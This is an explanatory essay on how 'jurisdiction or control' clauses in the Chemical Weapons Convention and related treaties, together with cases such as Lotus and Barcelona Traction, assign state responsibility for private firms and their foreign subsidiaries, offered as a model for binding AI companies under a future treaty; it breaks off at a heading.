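# "Jurisdiction or control" clauses in arms-control treaties as a model for binding AI firms

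## How can a treaty between states bind a company?

A "jurisdiction or control" clause in an arms-control treaty defines which activities a member state must prevent, beyond those of its own government. Versions of the phrase appear in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspection system, known as safeguards. All three regimes must cover private firms, and a firm may come from one country, belong to investors in a second and work in a third. A treaty limiting the development of advanced AI would face the same difficulty from the start, because private companies do most of that work and can do it on rented computers in other countries.

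A company cannot join a treaty between states. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, only states that have consented to be bound can be parties. A treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. The duty therefore reaches a company in two steps. A state first promises other states that it will prevent some activity. It then passes a law of its own, with licences, inspections or criminal penalties, and that law binds the company. If the legislature never passes that law, the company commits no offence, but the state is in breach, because Article 27 bars a party from using its internal law as an excuse.

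The promise also has to cover private conduct. By default, a state is not responsible for what private people and companies do on their own account, as the Australian lawyer Julie Dahlitz explained in *Extra-Territoriality and Weapons Proliferation* in 1992. A state may become responsible if it endorses the act afterwards or negligently fails to stop certain harms, such as attacks on foreigners, but neither exception would make a government answerable for every export or experiment by a local firm. Treaty negotiators who want that result have to write it into the treaty and specify which state must prevent the activity, declare it or open it to inspection.

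Negotiators cannot make just any state responsible. Dahlitz thought it absurd to hold a state responsible for events that it has neither the means nor the power to control. If a state's duty exceeds its power, negotiators must reduce the duty or increase the power. Lawyers call the legal part of that power jurisdiction.

### Making rules and enforcing them

States traditionally exercised jurisdiction over people, property and acts inside their own borders, with few exceptions. *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), a study by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, lists the growing number of multinational corporations among the reasons states now extend their jurisdiction further abroad. The Commission distinguishes the authority to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) from the authority to make people comply with them (enforcement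 jurisdiction). It also recognizes a third kind, the authority of courts to decide cases, which matters less here.

The limits on making rules are very different from the limits on enforcing them, and the case usually cited for this is the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas. The collier sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France argued that Turkey needed specific authority under international law to try him, while Turkey argued that it could do so unless a rule of international law prohibited it.

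The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey. It held that no state may use its power "in any form" on another's soil unless custom or a treaty permits it. But it left states broad freedom to make laws about events abroad and to try people at home for their part in them, subject only to specific prohibitions. It found no prohibition that protected Demons, since the effects of the alleged offence had occurred on a Turkish ship.

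The ban on enforcement abroad still applies. After Israel captured Adolf Eichmann in Argentina and took him away for trial, the Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation, and the International Law Commission cites the episode as an application of the rule. The ban does not apply when the state where enforcement takes place consents, and a state party that accepts international inspections in a treaty gives that consent in advance.

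The ruling on lawmaking has held up less well. Serdy (2026), who defends the judgment, concedes that almost everyone now disapproves of it. States reversed the result for ship collisions through several later treaties, and modern textbooks start from the opposite principle, that a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, but over events and people elsewhere only in a limited number of situations. The two approaches differ less in practice, because even the states with the boldest claims usually defend them on one of a few familiar grounds, as Gestri observed in *Jurisdiction over Private Extra-Territorial Activities under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1991).

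A state may forbid its nationals and companies to do something abroad, and punish them at home if they do it. The UN Legal Counsel took this position in a 1973 memorandum, which Dahlitz recounts, during the United Nations embargo on Southern Rhodesia. Switzerland had faced questions about the dealings of certain companies on its register, and its government had replied that a state may apply its legal rules only on its own territory. The Legal Counsel agreed that a state may enforce its rules only on its own territory, but rejected the claim that they cannot cover conduct abroad.

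The Legal Counsel had the stronger argument, at least on the principles in *Lotus*, because the Swiss argument failed to separate making law from enforcing it. The home state also has meaningful tools at home, and Dahlitz mentions fines, the denial of benefits and the removal of a company from the register. But it has no power to enter and inspect the foreign site, so it depends on the state that holds the territory to do that.

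### The grounds for making rules

Territory is the least controversial ground for jurisdiction. A state may regulate everyone within its borders, including foreigners and foreign companies. The principle also covers conduct that starts abroad and is completed at home, which is roughly how Turkey won its case. Some states go further and regulate foreign conduct merely because it has substantial effects in their own market. This "effects doctrine" is common in competition law and has caused considerable friction.

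Nationality is the other accepted ground. A state may make rules for its own nationals wherever they are, and the International Law Commission applies this to corporations as well as individuals. Gestri cites one limit, the jurist Ian Brownlie's view that a state should not force its nationals abroad to break the law of the place where they live. A company faces the same problem when its home and host governments give it contradictory orders.

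Other grounds for jurisdiction are less secure than these two. Under the protective principle, a state may punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its security or basic functions, such as espionage and counterfeiting. Gestri found that most writers accepted the principle in the abstract but agreed much less about applying it beyond these standard examples. A government that saw a foreign AI project as a danger to its security might well invoke the principle, and other governments would probably dispute the claim. Jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality has gained acceptance in recent decades, mainly for crimes such as terrorism, but it is of little use to a treaty meant to stop an activity before anyone gets hurt.

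The universality principle requires no link between the state and the crime, but it covers only a short list of acts that offend the whole international community, such as piracy, the slave trade and genocide. In 1991, Gestri thought it unrealistic to rely on universality against chemical weapons production in countries outside the planned convention, because customary law still allowed that production. Training an AI model is not an international crime either, so the same objection applies.

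Several states can have good grounds for jurisdiction at the same time. In the *Lotus* case, the question was whether Turkey had jurisdiction as well as France, so nobody had to show that France lacked it. Serdy regards such overlap as a normal and unavoidable result of dividing the Earth's land surface among states.

### Which state a company belongs to

The nationality ground applies to companies only if they have a nationality. A company is a legal person, which means that the law gives it rights and duties separate from those of its owners. In *Barcelona Traction*, the leading decision on corporate nationality, the International Court of Justice (1970) had to choose between the state where a company was formed and the state where most of its shareholders lived.

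Barcelona Traction, a holding company incorporated in Toronto in 1911, ran an electricity business in Catalonia through subsidiaries, three of them Canadian and the others Spanish. A Spanish court declared the parent bankrupt in 1948, and the group lost its Spanish business. Belgium brought a case against Spain on the ground that Belgians held about 88 percent of the parent's shares. The International Court of Justice held that Belgium had no right to bring the claim, because the injured party was the company and the company was Canadian. It therefore did not decide whether Spain had acted unlawfully.

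The International Court of Justice started from ordinary company law, under which a shareholder has no right to the company's assets while the company exists and normally cannot act in its name. Damage to the company may hurt the shareholder's interests without infringing the shareholder's rights. The Court then applied the traditional rule that the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose law it was incorporated and in whose territory it has its registered office. Canada had voluntarily stopped pressing Spain years earlier, but that did not pass the right to Belgium.

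The judgment may not fully apply to arms control, because it concerned diplomatic protection, the right of a state to bring a claim for an injured national, and not the power to regulate. Gestri nonetheless applies the same test of nationality to regulation, as European governments did in their disputes with the United States over American control of foreign subsidiaries. The rule itself is also somewhat flexible. Barcelona Traction had kept its accounts and share registers in Canada for half a century and held board meetings there for many years, so the judges were not dealing with a company whose only tie to its home state was its registration. Dahlitz notes that many European states look to a company's main office instead of its place of incorporation. States can also agree on another definition by treaty, as they do in tax treaties.

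The International Court of Justice also accepted that "lifting the corporate veil", which means ignoring the separation between a company and its owners, could play a role in international law similar to its role in domestic law. Domestic courts do this in exceptional cases, for instance to stop someone from using a company to evade a legal obligation. The judges found no such circumstances in the case before them.

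Whether a multinational company's home state may regulate its foreign office on the ground of nationality depends on the office's legal form. A branch has no legal personality of its own. It is part of the parent company and has the parent's nationality, and Gestri concludes that the parent's state of incorporation may regulate what the branch does. A subsidiary is a separate company. If its owners form it under foreign law, it has foreign nationality, even when the parent holds every share. This difference applies even if the engineers, equipment and chain of command are identical in the two cases.

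### One training run, four states

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. It needs specialized chips, usually thousands of them for a large model, housed in a building with a large supply of power and cooling. An operator keeps the machines running. A customer, who may also be the operator, supplies the code and data and gives the instructions. Staff write the code and watch the run, and can often do both remotely from another country. All of this may be supplied by one company or by several.

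A single AI training run can involve four states. Suppose a parent company incorporated in State A develops AI models. Its wholly owned subsidiary, incorporated in State B, rents computing power and directs the training run. The chips are in a data center in State C, the host state. A company from State D owns and operates that data center without a local subsidiary.

| State | Link to the training run | Ground for making rules | What it can act against at home |
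|---|---|---|---|
| A | The parent was formed there | Nationality, over the parent | The parent's offices, funds and directors |
| B | The subsidiary was formed there | Nationality, over the subsidiary | The subsidiary's offices and funds |
| C | The data center stands there | Territory, over everyone on the site | The building, the chips and the staff on site |
| D | The data center's owner was formed there | Nationality, over the owner | The owner's head office and funds |

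Four states have a link to the run, and there could easily be more, since the subsidiary's engineers might be citizens of a fifth state and work from a sixth. Only State C can send its police into the building without another state's permission, yet it may know nothing about the model on the chips. State A can put pressure on the people most likely to have ordered the run, but under the ordinary rule the company directing it is foreign to State A. If the parent had opened a branch in State B instead of a subsidiary, State A could have regulated the run as the conduct of its own company.

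Companies split across borders in this way long before AI, and arms-control lawyers noticed that this could help them evade a treaty. Dahlitz describes a company that obtains a licence to export goods with no military use and ships them to its subsidiary in another state party. The subsidiary adds components that make the goods fit for weapons, and the finished product goes to a state outside the treaty. She calls this "treaty laundering" and asks whether both governments along the route can disclaim responsibility for it.

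The table does not settle that question for the training run, because it shows only which states may make rules. Most disputes about jurisdiction are also about who may make rules, with one state claiming authority over conduct abroad and another objecting. Gestri points out that an arms-control treaty raises a different issue, which is how far a state must use its authority over private activities outside its territory. Negotiators could put the duty on State C because the chips are there, on State D because its company runs them, on State B because its company directs the work, or on State A because the parent could have stopped it.

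## What does "jurisdiction or control" mean in the Chemical Weapons Convention?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires states that have such weapons to destroy them. When a weapon, a factory or a company has links to more than one state, the convention mostly requires action from the state that governs the place where the weapon or factory is. The company's ownership usually makes no difference.

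The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the phrase "jurisdiction or control" in many provisions but defines neither term, even in Article II's twelve paragraphs of definitions. Its meaning has to come from general international law and from what governments have written about the text. The US government set out its reading in an *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, written before the treaty took effect. The United States took part in the negotiations, so this is a first-hand account of the drafting, but it is only one party's interpretation and other parties are free to disagree.

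### Weapons and weapons plants

Article I first covers a state's own conduct. Each state party promises "never under any circumstances" to make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. These promises have no geographical limit, so a government that makes nerve gas abroad still breaks them. The US government reads the ban on helping others as covering help to a corporation.

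The drafters used "jurisdiction or control" for the next problem, which was what to do about existing weapons and the factories that made them. Under Article I(2), a state must destroy the chemical weapons that it "owns or possesses" and also those "located in any place under its jurisdiction or control". Article I(4) applies the same formula to chemical weapons factories. A state can therefore have four kinds of link to a weapon or a factory:

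| | Legal link | Physical link |
|---|---|---|
| To the weapon or factory itself | Ownership | Possession |
| To the place where it is | Jurisdiction | Control |

Ownership, possession, jurisdiction or control is enough on its own to make a state responsible for chemical weapons. All four normally apply to a state's own arsenal, so ownership and possession matter separately only for weapons in places outside its jurisdiction or control. For example, a government that stores its chemical shells in a private warehouse abroad must destroy them because it owns them, even if it has no authority over the warehouse and no officials nearby. If its soldiers carry another army's chemical shells across a foreign country, it must destroy those too, because it possesses them. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the drafters wanted the formula to be as broad as possible while still using terms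 with a fairly settled legal meaning.

Two states can be responsible for the same object. If State D keeps shells in State C, State D is responsible because it owns them, and State C because they are on its territory. The US government likewise concludes that a state must destroy weapons factories on its territory even when they belong to another state. Separate rules on foreign bases and abandoned weapons divide the practical work between the two states.

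Article III also requires a state to declare any chemical weapons factory that it has owned or possessed at any time since 1 January 1946, or that has stood since then in a place under its jurisdiction or control, even if the factory has been demolished. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty from The Hague, uses the same four links (ownership, possession, jurisdiction and control) for laboratories and test sites that served mainly to develop chemical weapons. Its instructions for declaring them are in *Section J* (2008).

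### The part-owned company

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has a simpler formula. It covers biological agents and weapons in a state's possession or under its jurisdiction or control. "Jurisdiction" and "control" apply to the agents and weapons themselves, and the formula does not mention ownership. The chemical negotiators developed their own formula from this one, and in doing so found a case they could not resolve.

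According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the negotiators did not agree on whether a state party that owns part of a company in another state party "controls" a chemical agent the company develops.

Suppose State D's government holds 40 percent of the shares in a chemical company in State C. That may be enough to choose the board if thousands of small investors hold the rest, but it may not be enough to decide anything if a single investor holds the other 60 percent. A contract could also give State D a veto over new products, or the government could have enough votes to run the company but never use them. A treaty that made State D responsible for whatever it "controls" would need a rule for each of these arrangements, and State D would have an incentive to argue that its own arrangement did not count as control.

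The drafters avoided the problem by applying "jurisdiction" and "control" to the place where the agent is. International lawyers broadly agree on when a state has jurisdiction or control over a place, but they agree much less on when it controls a chemical. Under the new wording, State C must deal with the agent because the agent is there, whoever owns the company. A revised negotiating draft held by the United Nations already has this wording in Article I(2) but does not give reasons for the change, so this explanation relies on the American account.

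State D can still be responsible. If its government pays for the weapons work or encourages it, it breaks its promise not to help anyone make chemical weapons, which applies everywhere. If its officials physically hold the agent, State D possesses it. State D is less likely to own the agent. Under the rule in *Barcelona Traction*, the agent belongs to the company, even if the government holds shares in the company. A tribunal might decide otherwise if the government had set up the company as a front.

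The treaty still leaves a gap when a state is a passive shareholder. If State D merely fails to use its votes to stop the work, no clause in Article I clearly applies to it, and the duty to intervene falls on State C. This is tolerable when State C is a party to the treaty and has a working government. If State C has never joined, no state has a duty based on where the work is done, however many parties to the treaty own shares in the company.

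### Which places count

The US government defines a place under a state's jurisdiction or control as one where the state exercises "legal or physical control of activities". Its examples of places under jurisdiction are the state's territory, ships and aircraft registered under its flag and, "in certain cases", the territory of another state. The government does not specify those cases. Its examples of places under control are occupied territory and military and government facilities abroad, including bases.

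Most of this list is American interpretation. The treaty mentions territory in several clauses, but its general formula doesn't mention ships, bases or occupation. The additions are mostly uncontroversial. In the *Lotus* case, the judges treated a Turkish ship as a place where Turkish law could apply. The treaty text also gives some support for including bases. Article III requires a state to report weapons on its own territory that another state owns and possesses, if they are in a place under another state's jurisdiction or control. That clause makes sense only if one state can have jurisdiction or control over a place inside another.

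Some clauses refer to "any place" under a state's jurisdiction or control, while others refer to its territory "or any other place" under its jurisdiction or control. The US government gives both versions the same scope, though a lawyer might argue that the longer one covers more. It explains the difference as an accident of drafting, because the two versions had different starting points in the negotiations. The word "other" supports the US reading, since it implies that a state's territory is already a place under its jurisdiction or control.

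The American list does not mention privately owned factories abroad. The list is only illustrative, so the omission does not prove that such factories fall outside the formula. A state may make rules for its own companies wherever they operate, so it arguably has legal control over what its company does inside a foreign factory. That control would bring the factory within the American definition.

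I̶n̶ that case almost any foreign plant would be under the jurisdiction of its owner's home state.

But accepting this argument would bring back the disputes about corporate control that the drafters were trying to avoid. It would also leave little purpose for Article VII(1)(c), a separate clause on what a state's nationals do abroad. If nationality alone put a place under a state's jurisdiction, the clauses about places would already cover those nationals. The better reading is that a place is under a state's jurisdiction when the state has authority over the place itself, and so over anyone there.

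### Peaceful chemistry

Most chemical companies never make weapons, but many handle substances that could go into one. Article VI(2) covers these companies by giving each state two duties. The state must ensure that people develop, make, keep, transfer and use toxic chemicals and their precursors only for permitted purposes, such as industry, farming, medicine and research. It must also open certain chemicals and facilities to international verification through declarations and inspections.

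The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with a history as weapons and little commercial use, along with their close precursors. Schedule 2 chemicals carry a lower but still significant risk, and Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry produces in large quantities. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals and could switch to making more dangerous ones.

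Both duties in Article VI(2) apply within a state's territory or "any other place under its jurisdiction or control". The clause omits ownership and possession, which matter so much for weapons. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* doesn't explain the omission, but there is a practical reason for it. If the owner's state and the territorial state both declared the same plant, the OPCW would receive two reports on the same chemicals and would have to work out that they overlapped.

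### Rules for private persons

Under Article VII(1)(a), each state must prohibit people and companies from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do, and must penalize violations. This applies on the state's territory and in any other place under its jurisdiction "as recognized by international law". The quoted words suggest that a government cannot use the treaty to claim authority it did not already have.

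Subparagraph (b) requires a state to "not permit" forbidden activities in any place under its control. The US government understands "prohibit" to mean passing legislation with criminal, civil or administrative penalties, and "not permit" to mean simply not allowing the activity. Both duties apply regardless of the nationality of the person or company, so a foreign-owned firm in State C is under the same prohibition as a local one.

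Articles I and VI treat jurisdiction and control as alternatives with the same consequences, but Article VII gives them different consequences. This difference suits an occupying army, the United States' example for subparagraph (b). The occupier may have limited authority to make law for the territory, but its soldiers can close down a laboratory.

The US government applies subparagraph (b) only to places that are under a state's control but not its jurisdiction. The treaty has no such restriction, and a state normally has both jurisdiction and control over its own territory. Suppose State C passes a good criminal law and then ignores a company that is openly breaking it. On the literal text, State C has breached subparagraph (b) by permitting the activity in a place under its control. On the American reading, subparagraph (b) doesn't apply to State C's home territory. State C would probably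 still be in breach of Article VI(2), which requires it to take the measures necessary to "ensure" that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes, because a law does little to ensure this if it isn't enforced.

### A foreign-owned plant in State C

This example uses State C and State D from the data center example, but with a chemical plant instead of a data center. The plant is in State C and produces 5,000 tonnes of acetone a year. A company incorporated in State D owns and operates it. Both states are parties to the treaty. Acetone is not on any of the treaty's three schedules, but the treaty requires a declaration for plant sites that synthesize more than 200 tonnes of such organic chemicals in a year.

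State C must declare the plant. Because the plant makes no weapons, Article VI(2) applies, and the duty to declare depends on where the plant is. State D has no such duty because the site is neither on its territory nor one of its bases. Ownership does not count under Article VI(2), even if State D's government owns the company.

The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), which gives non-binding guidance to the national offices that prepare declarations, supports this answer. The form for such a plant has a space for the name of the owner or operating company, but none for its nationality. The address must be the plant's physical location, and the instructions specifically rule out the owner's or operator's head office. Tanzman and Kellman's *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2000) likewise includes the owner and location in the information required for plants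 that handle Schedule 2 chemicals. The owner's identity helps the OPCW identify the plant, but it does not determine which state submits the form.

The rules for a sale also imply that responsibility does not follow the owner. If the company from State D sells the plant to a company from State E, the OPCW recommends that State C keep the same identifying code for the site. For Schedule 2 and 3 plants, a state must give at least five days' notice before certain unplanned changes, such as starting work with an additional listed chemical, but it can report a change in the owner's name in its next regular declaration. These rules would not work if responsibility followed the owner, because the sale would then move the plant from State D's declarations to State E's.

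The one role of company control in the system is to determine where one plant site ends and the next begins. The treaty defines a plant site as a local group of plants under "one operational control", so if two firms run neighbouring plants in the same industrial park, State C may have to declare two sites instead of one. State C is responsible for both because they are on its territory.

State C depends on its own law to get the information. The OPCW lists inadequate national legislation as one reason governments' trade figures don't match, because some national offices lack the power to collect all the data they need. Britain's powers come from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. According to DESNZ, the British energy ministry, the country submits detailed declarations on its plant sites every year, and most declared industrial sites are eligible for inspection. The Verification Annex, in the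 copy published by the Federation of American Scientists, also uses location to identify the inspected state, which it defines first as the state that has the place on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control.

A shipment between the plant and its parent company can count as an export even though the chemical stays within one corporate group. Suppose the plant also makes a Schedule 3 chemical and ships some to the parent's factory in State D. Voluntary guidelines that the parties adopted in 2008 define an export as the physical movement of the chemical out of one state's territory, or another place under its jurisdiction or control, and into another's. State C therefore reports an export and State D an import. If the parent instead sold the chemical to another firm from State D and left it in a tank in State C, there would be no export.

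Governments do not always apply this correctly. The OPCW describes mismatches between declared imports and exports as a major and long-standing problem. One possible cause is that the importing state names the country that issued the invoice instead of the country that sent the goods. Clerical errors, mixtures and shipments over the New Year also cause mismatches. The OPCW can at least detect the errors, because two governments report on the same physical shipment and it can compare their figures.

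If the plant secretly starts to make nerve agent, State C must declare it as a weapons factory and destroy it under Article I(4), and State C's penal law must apply to the people and the company responsible. If a private company owns the plant, State D still has no duty under Article I(4), because State D itself does not own it. If a ministry of State D owns the plant directly, State D must also declare and destroy it, although State D had no duty even to report the plant while it made acetone.

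## Does the Chemical Weapons Convention reach a company's subsidiary abroad?

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require a state to control its companies' foreign subsidiaries, or even what its own companies do abroad. Its rule for citizens is stricter. If a company makes nerve agent at its own plant abroad, its home state must have a law that punishes any of the state's citizens who take part, but that law need not punish the company.

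Article VII(1)(c) requires each state to extend its penal law to forbidden activities "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality, in conformity with international law". Natural persons are human beings, as opposed to legal persons such as companies. Article VII(1)(a), on activities at home, names both, so the drafters plainly meant to leave companies out of subparagraph (c). The *Article-by-Article Analysis* confirms that states need not extend their legislation to corporations abroad.

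Article I(1)(d) forbids a state to help anyone make chemical weapons, and Article VII(1)(a) obliges the state to impose the same prohibition on people and companies on its territory. A head office that sends plans, money or ingredients to a chemical weapons plant abroad gives that help at home, so its home state must treat this as an offence.

Suppose a parent company incorporated in State A has an interest in a nerve agent plant in State B. State A is a party to the treaty. Its duties depend on who does what:

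| Conduct | State A's duty toward the company | State A's duty toward its citizens |
|---|---|---|
| The head office in State A orders, funds or supplies the work | Prohibit and punish | Prohibit and punish |
| The parent's branch in State B does the work without help from home | None | Prohibit and punish |
| A subsidiary incorporated in State B does the work without help from home | None | Prohibit and punish |
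| The head office knows about the work and does nothing | Probably none | Probably none |

If State B is also a party, it must prohibit the work and punish those responsible, whoever owns the plant. If State B has never joined, the treaty's only requirement for the plant itself is that parties apply their laws to their own citizens there.

### How the drafters left companies out

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the convention by repeatedly updating a draft known as the rolling text. Gestri compared two versions and found that the 1990 text had no provision on what a state's nationals do abroad. The 1991 text added subparagraph (c), which was already limited to natural persons.

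In between, the chairman of the negotiating committee had consulted governments about jurisdiction. According to the resulting working paper, governments generally accepted that a state could regulate everyone on its territory. They disagreed about how far states were "able and/or willing" to punish their nationals abroad, whether individuals or companies. The 1991 clause settled the question for individuals.

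States' inability to punish companies for acts abroad may have been as much of a problem as their unwillingness. Some countries, including Germany, do not hold companies criminally liable and impose administrative fines on them instead. But the treaty also accepts civil and administrative penalties, which would have worked just as well for companies abroad, so differences between legal systems cannot fully explain why the treaty left those companies out.

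The final treaty is stricter on companies at home than the 1991 draft was. In the draft, subparagraph (a) required states to prohibit weapons work by people and companies on their territory, but the duty to enact penal legislation appeared only in subparagraph (c), which covered natural persons. Read literally, the draft required states to punish people for this work but only to prohibit companies from doing it. The final text puts the duty to enact penal legislation in subparagraph (a), where it applies to both. The negotiators reworked these clauses after 1991 but did not extend subparagraph (c) to companies.

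They also had time to do so. Gestri presented his criticism at a workshop in Rome in November 1991. Two months later, the negotiating committee sent an updated draft to the Conference on Disarmament (1992) and recommended it as the basis for further negotiation. States signed the treaty in January 1993.

The US government describes the result as a compromise between supporters and opponents of extraterritorial reach, and adds that the nationality of individuals causes less dispute than that of corporations. This is a good explanation for leaving out subsidiaries, but a weaker one for leaving out companies that a state has itself incorporated. *Barcelona Traction* had already treated the place of incorporation as the traditional test of a company's nationality, and few governments would have denied that a company has the nationality of the state where it was formed.

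A lawyer could argue that subparagraph (a) closes part of the gap. It requires a state to prohibit certain activities by "natural and legal persons anywhere on its territory". A company with its registered office in State A is arguably always on State A's territory, even when its branch works elsewhere, so State A would have to prohibit the branch's activities too. But Gestri and the US government took "on its territory" to limit where the activity happens, and a court would probably give weight to how negotiators and commentators at the time understood the words.

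### Gestri's answers for branches and subsidiaries

Gestri thought that companies could use the omission to evade the treaty by moving weapons work to states that had not joined. In a recent precedent, companies controlled by Western nationals but operating in developing countries, particularly India, had reportedly sold large quantities of chemical weapons material to Iraq and other Middle Eastern states.

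For branches, Gestri proposed requiring each state party to forbid every company incorporated under its law from doing anything incompatible with the convention, anywhere in the world. He expected no special objections, because the nationality principle already covers branches.

Gestri's remedy would not have covered subsidiaries, so a company could have escaped it by incorporating its foreign office as a separate firm, often a routine step. He therefore asked whether the treaty should require states to lift the corporate veil, at least when a parent uses a foreign subsidiary to get around the ban. He found some support in *Barcelona Traction* but left the question open and doubted that governments would agree to such a duty.

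The American law professor David Koplow had examined the same problem a year earlier in *Long Arms and Chemical Arms* (1990). Gestri cites him on the difference between what states may regulate abroad and what the treaty would require them to regulate. A duty to regulate abroad would bind even states that had objected to extraterritorial laws for decades.

The gap is smaller today than when Gestri wrote, because almost every state has joined the convention. It has 193 parties, and only four UN members are not among them: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. A company that moves weapons work abroad will nearly always end up in a state that must forbid it. But some of those states may not have done so. By July 2025, 27 parties had not reported any implementing legislation, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). If the host state is one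 of them, it may be in breach of the treaty, but the parent company's home state still has no duty to step in.

### The disputes over American subsidiaries

Governments resisted a duty to control foreign subsidiaries because they had already argued with the United States over the same idea. From the 1950s onwards, the United States repeatedly applied its trade embargoes to companies incorporated abroad that Americans owned or controlled.

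The regulations for the embargo on China, for example, bound "persons subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and defined that phrase to include any company that such persons owned or controlled, directly or indirectly. A French company that did all its business in France could thus become subject to American law because an American corporation held its shares.

In 1965, the American government ordered the Fruehauf Corporation to stop its French subsidiary, Fruehauf France, from carrying out a contract to supply truck trailers bound for China. The parent passed the order on. Both companies faced civil and criminal penalties if they disobeyed. Three French directors of the subsidiary went to a French court, which appointed an administrator to take temporary control of the company and carry out the contract. After the judgment, the American government dropped the matter.

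The United States had directed its order at an American company, which it clearly had the power to regulate. But the parent could obey only by using its control over the subsidiary, and a French court could suspend that control because the subsidiary was in France. A duty on the parent is therefore easier to defend legally than a duty on the subsidiary, but its effect depends just as much on whether the host state lets the parent direct the subsidiary.

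A much larger dispute followed in 1982, over a pipeline to bring Soviet gas from Siberia to Western Europe. After the imposition of martial law in Poland, the Reagan administration barred American firms from taking part in the project. At first its rules covered only companies incorporated in the United States. On 22 June 1982, it extended them in three ways. They now prohibited:

- foreign subsidiaries of American companies from doing oil and gas business with the Soviet Union;
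- foreigners from re-exporting oil and gas equipment with American components;
- companies abroad from exporting equipment that they had made with American technology.

European governments wanted the gas and opposed the measures. In August the European Community objected that they regulated companies "not of U.S. nationality" for what they did outside the United States. It cited *Barcelona Traction* and argued that the judgment's test of nationality reflected a general principle, which applied beyond the diplomatic protection of companies. Britain and France used legislation to forbid companies on their territory, including American-owned ones, to comply. Several companies shipped their equipment to the Soviet Union, and the United States denied them American exports in response.

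A Dutch court considered the legal question in September 1982. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to supply equipment for the pipeline but withheld it because of the embargo. Its French customer, Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles, sued, and the District Court at The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. The court held that the nationality principle gave the United States no authority over Sensor, because Sensor was organized under Dutch law and had its registered office and real centre of administration in the Netherlands.

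The court's reasoning was strong on the facts, but the facts were favourable because Sensor was Dutch by every test the court considered. The judgment therefore does not settle what happens when a company's registered office is in one state and its real management in another. It also came from a single trial court. The diplomatic record matters more, because many governments took the same position over many years. In 1984, the British trade secretary called the American claims "the most persistent source of tension" between the two countries.

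Even so, the opponents were not entirely consistent. The European Community applied its competition law to foreign parents through their European subsidiaries, on the theory that parent and subsidiary formed a single economic entity. Sweden's ban on investment in South Africa covered the foreign subsidiaries of Swedish companies, and Denmark had a similar law. In wartime, governments on both sides had disregarded local incorporation when determining whether a company was under enemy control. Gestri concluded that practice generally supported treating subsidiaries as separate from their parents, but he could not say whether the rule allowed exceptions.

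These cases are also an imperfect guide to a weapons ban. In the Fruehauf and pipeline disputes, the host government wanted the trade to go ahead, and the United States was imposing its foreign policy on allies that disagreed with it. If both states belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, they have already agreed that the activity is illegal, so the host would have little reason to protect a nerve agent plant from the parent company's home state. Gestri's survey offers some evidence of this difference. He mentions Canadian protests against American rules on subsidiaries trading with Cuba, but none against similar rules for Rhodesia, which was under a United Nations embargo.

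Governments still had reason to worry about the precedent, because accepting a duty to regulate foreign subsidiaries in one treaty would make it harder to tell the United States that international law forbade the practice elsewhere. The United States itself showed little interest in regulating foreign subsidiaries over chemical weapons. At a Senate hearing in June 1989, a senior State Department official seemed to rule out applying American sanctions law extraterritorially to firms that helped spread them.

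The United States could end the Fruehauf dispute by backing down because nothing obliged it to enforce its embargo against a French company. If it had owed other states a treaty duty to enforce the embargo, backing down would have put it in breach.

### Imhausen-Chemie and the plant at Rabta

While the negotiators were arguing about jurisdiction, a scandal showed how much a private company could contribute to another country's weapons programme. In the 1980s, Libya built a plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli. Libya called it a pharmaceutical factory, but the United States accused it of making chemical weapons there. Companies from West Germany and Belgium helped build the plant, according to The Trench (2018), a website on chemical and biological disarmament.

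The best known of them was Imhausen-Chemie, a chemical company from Lahr in south-western Germany. It disguised its work on Rabta as a pharmaceutical project in Hong Kong. In June 1990, a court in Mannheim sentenced its managing director, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, to five years in prison for export and tax offences.

The West German government responded by rewriting its export laws. The cabinet made proposals in February 1989, and a draft bill followed that May. The bill then met opposition in parliament's Economics Committee, and the final draft was not ready until May 1990 (J. Badelt, in The Trench's *Proceedings of the 2nd Annual Conference on Chemical Warfare*, 2018).

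In November 1990, Germany also amended its War Weapons Control Act to make it a crime to develop, produce or trade in chemical weapons, or to help someone else do so. The new provisions applied to Germans abroad regardless of local law, so Germany could now prosecute a German engineer for chemical weapons work in Libya without having to prove an illegal export from Germany. Germany had therefore adopted the approach of subparagraph (c) before that clause appeared in the rolling text.

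Most of what Imhausen-Chemie did for Rabta would fall under today's rules on territory, although people often cite the case as one of a company escaping control by working abroad. The company planned and supplied the project from Germany. Article VII(1)(a) would require Germany to forbid that help and punish both the managers and the company, even though the plant was in Libya. Subparagraph (c) would cover German engineers at the site. It omits companies, but that would have made little difference in 1989, when the weakness was in German domestic law.

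The omission would have mattered a great deal, however, if the company had used a real Hong Kong subsidiary, with its own money and chemists, instead of a cover story. If that subsidiary had designed and supplied the plant without German staff or help from Lahr, the convention would not have required Germany to act. Responsibility would have fallen on the authorities in Hong Kong.

### What states have enacted

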